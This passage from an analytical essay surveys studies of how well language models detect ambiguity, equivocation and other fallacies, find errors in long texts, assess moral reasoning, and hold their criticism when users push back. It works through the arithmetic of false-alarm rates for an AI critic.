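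*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tests whether a model can find out which reading of an ambiguous request a user has in mind. It scores the final answer and counts the conversations free of wrong assumptions and repeated or irrelevant questions. One of its data sets has 747 ambiguous requests for charts, with about three readings each. Closed-weight models generally did better than open-weight ones.

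Someone who wants a chart usually knows which chart she wants, but someone who offers the lawgiver argument may have no single sense of "law" in mind, which may be why the argument convinces her. It is then useful for a critic to ask which sense she means, because she can't answer without giving up part of her argument.

*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a tool for scientific data analysis that already works rather like an AI critic. Before writing any code, the tool quotes the ambiguous phrase, explains why the ambiguity could affect the analysis, and gives the user a choice between a recommended reading and an alternative. A recommendation makes sense when a field has a standard method, but in a philosophical argument it could push the user towards an answer. Two readings may also be too few, since philosophers who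 think that laws of nature govern what happens would want a third.

Unclear definitions are harder to detect when something is missing. For *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers falsified definitions of technical terms and asked models to find the problem. Every model missed the same 69 falsified definitions, and 62 of these had a structural fault, such as a missing qualifier. One original definition described systems in which the interaction "between the user and the system" resembles a human dialogue. The falsified version omitted the quoted words, so it also covered two machines that exchange messages, but no model detected the problem. The researchers suggest that the models' background knowledge filled the gap. People also make this kind of mistake when they proofread their own writing.

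### Naming a fallacy

In the usual test of fallacy detection, a model reads a short text and names the fallacy it contains, if any. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that good scores on such tests are misleading. An appeal to authority, for example, is sound when it cites a climatologist on the climate but not when it cites a talk-show host, though both arguments follow the same pattern. Testing whether a model can tell them apart requires sound arguments that share a fallacy's pattern. Two annotators found only three such arguments among 183 texts that four existing benchmarks had classed as free of fallacies.

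One language model wrote the missing arguments and another filtered them. Human annotators checked 72 of the remaining arguments and confirmed that 67 were valid. A small classifier trained to detect fallacies wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the valid texts in one benchmark, but 58.9 percent of the new arguments. A second set of arguments, on the same topics but with different patterns, showed why. The classifier labelled 85.9 percent of these with the fallacy whose pattern they followed. It had learned to recognise an appeal to an expert, for example, but not to judge whether the appeal was a good one.

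General-purpose models showed the same tendency more weakly. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1 percent of the benchmark's valid texts and 37.6 percent of the valid arguments built on a fallacy's pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9 and 66.6 percent, and Qwen3.6-27B flagged about 33 percent of each.

These false-alarm rates are high but unstable. When asked only whether a text was fallacious, and not which type of fallacy it contained, both Claude models flagged the benchmark's own texts more often than the new arguments. Singh and colleagues warn that rates on constructed arguments don't predict how often a detector would be wrong in actual use. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may well have made their answers worse.

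The study gives a rough idea of how well people spot fallacies. While checking the new arguments, three annotators also saw eight planted fallacies, and caught seven, seven and six of them. But eight is a small sample, and the annotators were helped by something the models didn't have. For each argument, they could see the question that separates good uses of its pattern from bad ones, such as whether the person cited is a real expert.

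The eight fallacies in this study do not include equivocation, though the same test would work for it, with sound arguments like the one about the statutes of France. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), which takes its examples from Reddit, includes equivocation as one of its types. One post asks how many words a picture of one word is worth. Someone who writes a joke like that wants readers to notice the flaw, whereas someone who equivocates by accident usually hasn't noticed it.

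### How many warnings are right

Suppose a critic examines 1,000 arguments, of which 100 contain a serious equivocation. It catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900. It has then issued 215 warnings, of which only 80, or about 37 percent, are right. This is so even though it wrongly flags only 15 percent of the arguments without the fault, because there are nine times as many of those. In general, the share of warnings that are right is

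cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of arguments that contain the fault, c is the share of those that the critic catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. In the example, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.135). If half of the arguments contained an equivocation, as they might on a worksheet for a logic class, the same critic would be right 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.075), or about 84 percent, of the time. A company could test its critic on such a worksheet and honestly report a figure that careful writers would never see.

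If we replace the 15 percent in the first example with Claude Sonnet 5's two rates, about 27 or 19 percent of the warnings would be right. This is only an illustration, since those rates come from tests on other fallacies and change with the prompt.

A user who takes six minutes to check each warning spends about 16 minutes for every real fault she finds. A user who rewrites every flagged argument without checking does worse, because she rewrites 135 arguments that didn't need it in order to repair 80 that did. The absence of a warning is more reliable in this example. Of the 785 arguments the critic passes, 20 contain an equivocation, or about 2.5 percent, compared with 10 percent of the full set.

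### Faults in long texts

In a long text, the critic also has to decide where to look. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 errors, each inserted into a research paper and undermining one of its key claims. Five models listed the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, including the error in its first ten candidates 39.1 percent of the time. Even then, up to nine of the ten passages didn't contain the inserted error, though some might have contained real faults already in the paper. A user who spent six minutes on each passage would need an hour to check all ten, and more often than not wouldn't find the error.

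The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to newer ones, but the comparison with the business test is still useful. In that test, models that were given the number of ambiguities to look for found nearly all of them, while here the best model missed most of the errors even with ten attempts.

Language models sometimes find faults in a long text that they weren't asked to look for. In his 2024 essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl complained that language models could explain a difficult optimisation method but couldn't reliably say which European countries start with "Q". When he gave the final draft to OpenAI's o1-preview to check for typos, it flagged the example as misleading because there are no such countries. It's debatable whether the example was faulty, since a reliable model could simply have answered "none". Noichl kept his conclusion, and the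 comment didn't affect his main argument. The comment was useful, but we can't tell from it what else the model missed.

### Critics of moral reasoning

Lara and Deckers wanted their assistant to help people with moral judgments, which often have no agreed answer to score against. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) criticize this proposal for not specifying how the assistant should reason. They suggest that it first derive a precept for the situation from a general value, then judge an action by that precept. In one of their cases, a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to die. The value of sanctity yields the precept of upholding the sanctity of life, which the doctor's action violates. The first step is harder because several precepts could serve the same value.

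The researchers scored both steps. When models graded reasoning that somebody else had supplied, the best of them matched the human annotators' grades 42 percent of the time for the first step and 71 percent for the second. The gap is smaller than it looks, because there were five possible grades for the first step and only two for the second, so guessing would give 20 and 50 percent. The models seemed much better at producing reasoning of their own, and Gemma 3 12B scored 80 and 98 percent. But the grader was another model, which had agreed with people on only 75 percent of its test cases, so a score of 98 percent mostly means that this grader was satisfied. For a critic, the lower scores are the relevant ones, because its job is to assess other people's reasoning. (The study covered only openly available models and left out those that reason at length before answering.)

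Evaluations like this one are still in the minority. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the model's verdict, but only 27 assessed the quality of its reasoning, 28 checked whether its verdicts were consistent, and 23 tested whether it could weigh the morally relevant facts. Three tested whether it could recognize when it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict. This gap would be serious for a system that makes decisions, but it is less serious for one used as a critic, because the user can judge the reasons herself.

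A model's verdict can also depend on wording. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) describes 2022 work by Albrecht and colleagues in which some models with "superhuman" scores on ethics data sets reversed their verdicts when a case was reworded without changing its moral content. Current models may not be so easily swayed, but the test is a good one for any critic. If a critic finds an equivocation in one version of an argument, it should also find it in a paraphrase.

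Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a complementary test that varies something relevant, the strength of the reasons for a choice. It uses sets of seven statements, ordered from the weakest reason to the strongest, such as saving one life, ten lives and a hundred lives. A model had to choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative, and should have chosen the stronger statements more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, compared with 10 percent for a model that had been through only the first stage of training. A model with inconsistent judgments could still correctly tell a user that hers conflict. Its criticism would be useful, though she would have less reason to ask for its opinion.

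The evidence on whether models can pick out morally important facts has changed quickly. Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new cases that mixed these facts with irrelevant ones, and three of the six models did worse than ordinary people at identifying the important ones. Lazar reports that in a later study of 1,000 cases, adding distracting material made little difference to the facts that models picked out. He suggests that models may have largely mastered this skill, or that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it badly. Because the later study compared each model's answers with and without distractions, it is good evidence that the models weren't distracted but weaker evidence that they picked the right facts.

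### Criticism under pressure

An AI critic is of little use if it gives in too easily when a user disputes its criticism. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with factual questions. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly and on which it hadn't accepted a false claim made without argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 405B withstood equivocation only 29.4 percent of the time. On one set of questions, it did so 19 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4 and 92 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

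The arguments also used invented facts, so a model may have given way to the false evidence rather than to the play on words. False evidence can't fully explain Llama's results, because Llama resisted most other fallacies much better when those used the same mixture of true and false claims. However, these models are old, and they were defending an answer rather than a criticism.

A better test of an AI critic would start with the lawgiver argument and let the critic object to it. The user would then give either a bad defence, such as "everybody knows what a law is", or a good one, such as an independent reason to think that regularities in nature need a lawgiver. The critic should keep its objection if the defence is bad and revise it if the defence is good. The test needs both kinds of defence because a critic that never revised its objections would pass if it faced only bad ones.

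A model asked to find faults could also invent them. The models in *Trick or Neat* that said "yes" too often when asked about ambiguity had a simple form of this problem. A model told to find exactly three faults in a text that contains only one must invent the other two to comply. Users should probably ask whether there is a serious fault before asking what it is. This may not be enough, because the Claude models in the fallacy study became relatively harsher on ordinary valid texts when they only had to say whether something was wrong.

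### Whether users reason better

Even an accurate critic might not make its users better at reasoning. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) aims to improve people's reasoning through Socratic questioning and critical argumentation. A study of whether such teaching works would have to randomly assign people to receive it or not, and later test both groups on new arguments without the critic's help.

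The test should include sound arguments. Suppose people reject 50 of 100 fallacious arguments and 20 of 100 sound ones before the teaching, and 80 and 50 afterwards. They catch many more fallacies, but the difference is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling the two kinds apart. They have only become more suspicious, as we might expect if they learned from a critic that raises many false alarms.

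Asking readers which essays seem better reasoned would also be a risky way to measure improvement. Kilov and colleagues had nearly 600 people compare pairs of answers about their new cases, and professional philosophers' answers did no better than other people's. Philosophers may have no advantage with everyday dilemmas, or the judges may have been unable to see it. Lazar notes that such judgments often depend on an answer's length and style. A chatbot could easily improve both without improving anyone's reasoning.

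### What an ability account and a model account would say

On an ability account, the small classifier in the fallacy study doesn't understand what is wrong with a bad appeal to authority, because it can name the pattern but can't tell a bad use from a good one. It resembles the models in the Potemkin study that could define a concept but then misapplied it. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted most of the sound arguments, so on this account it understands fallacies better than the classifier does, though not necessarily fully.

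It is less clear whether a model understands an ambiguity if it can identify the ambiguous question when asked, but otherwise just answers it. An ability theorist could say that the model understands the ambiguity and doesn't use that understanding, like an editor who reads a friend's letter without correcting it. The editor, though, could have chosen to look for mistakes without being prompted. If the model needs the prompt every time, some of the credit for finding the ambiguity belongs to whoever asked.

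A model account of understanding concerns what happens inside the network. *Trick or Neat* also reports that linear probes trained on the models' activations reliably separated ambiguous sentences from clear ones, although most of the models struggled to do so in their answers. The activations contained the information, but the models apparently made little use of it when they replied. To confirm this, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the answers changed, as they did with the Othello network. If the probes are right, these models already represent ambiguity, and training might teach them to use that representation.

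The falsified definitions raise a different problem for a model account. The AI systems probably had a good internal model of how people talk to computers, and this knowledge may have kept them from noticing the missing words. Similarly, a critic that knows a lot about laws could fill a gap in the lawgiver argument with a premise the user never stated. To find the gap, it has to represent what she wrote separately from what it knows about the subject.
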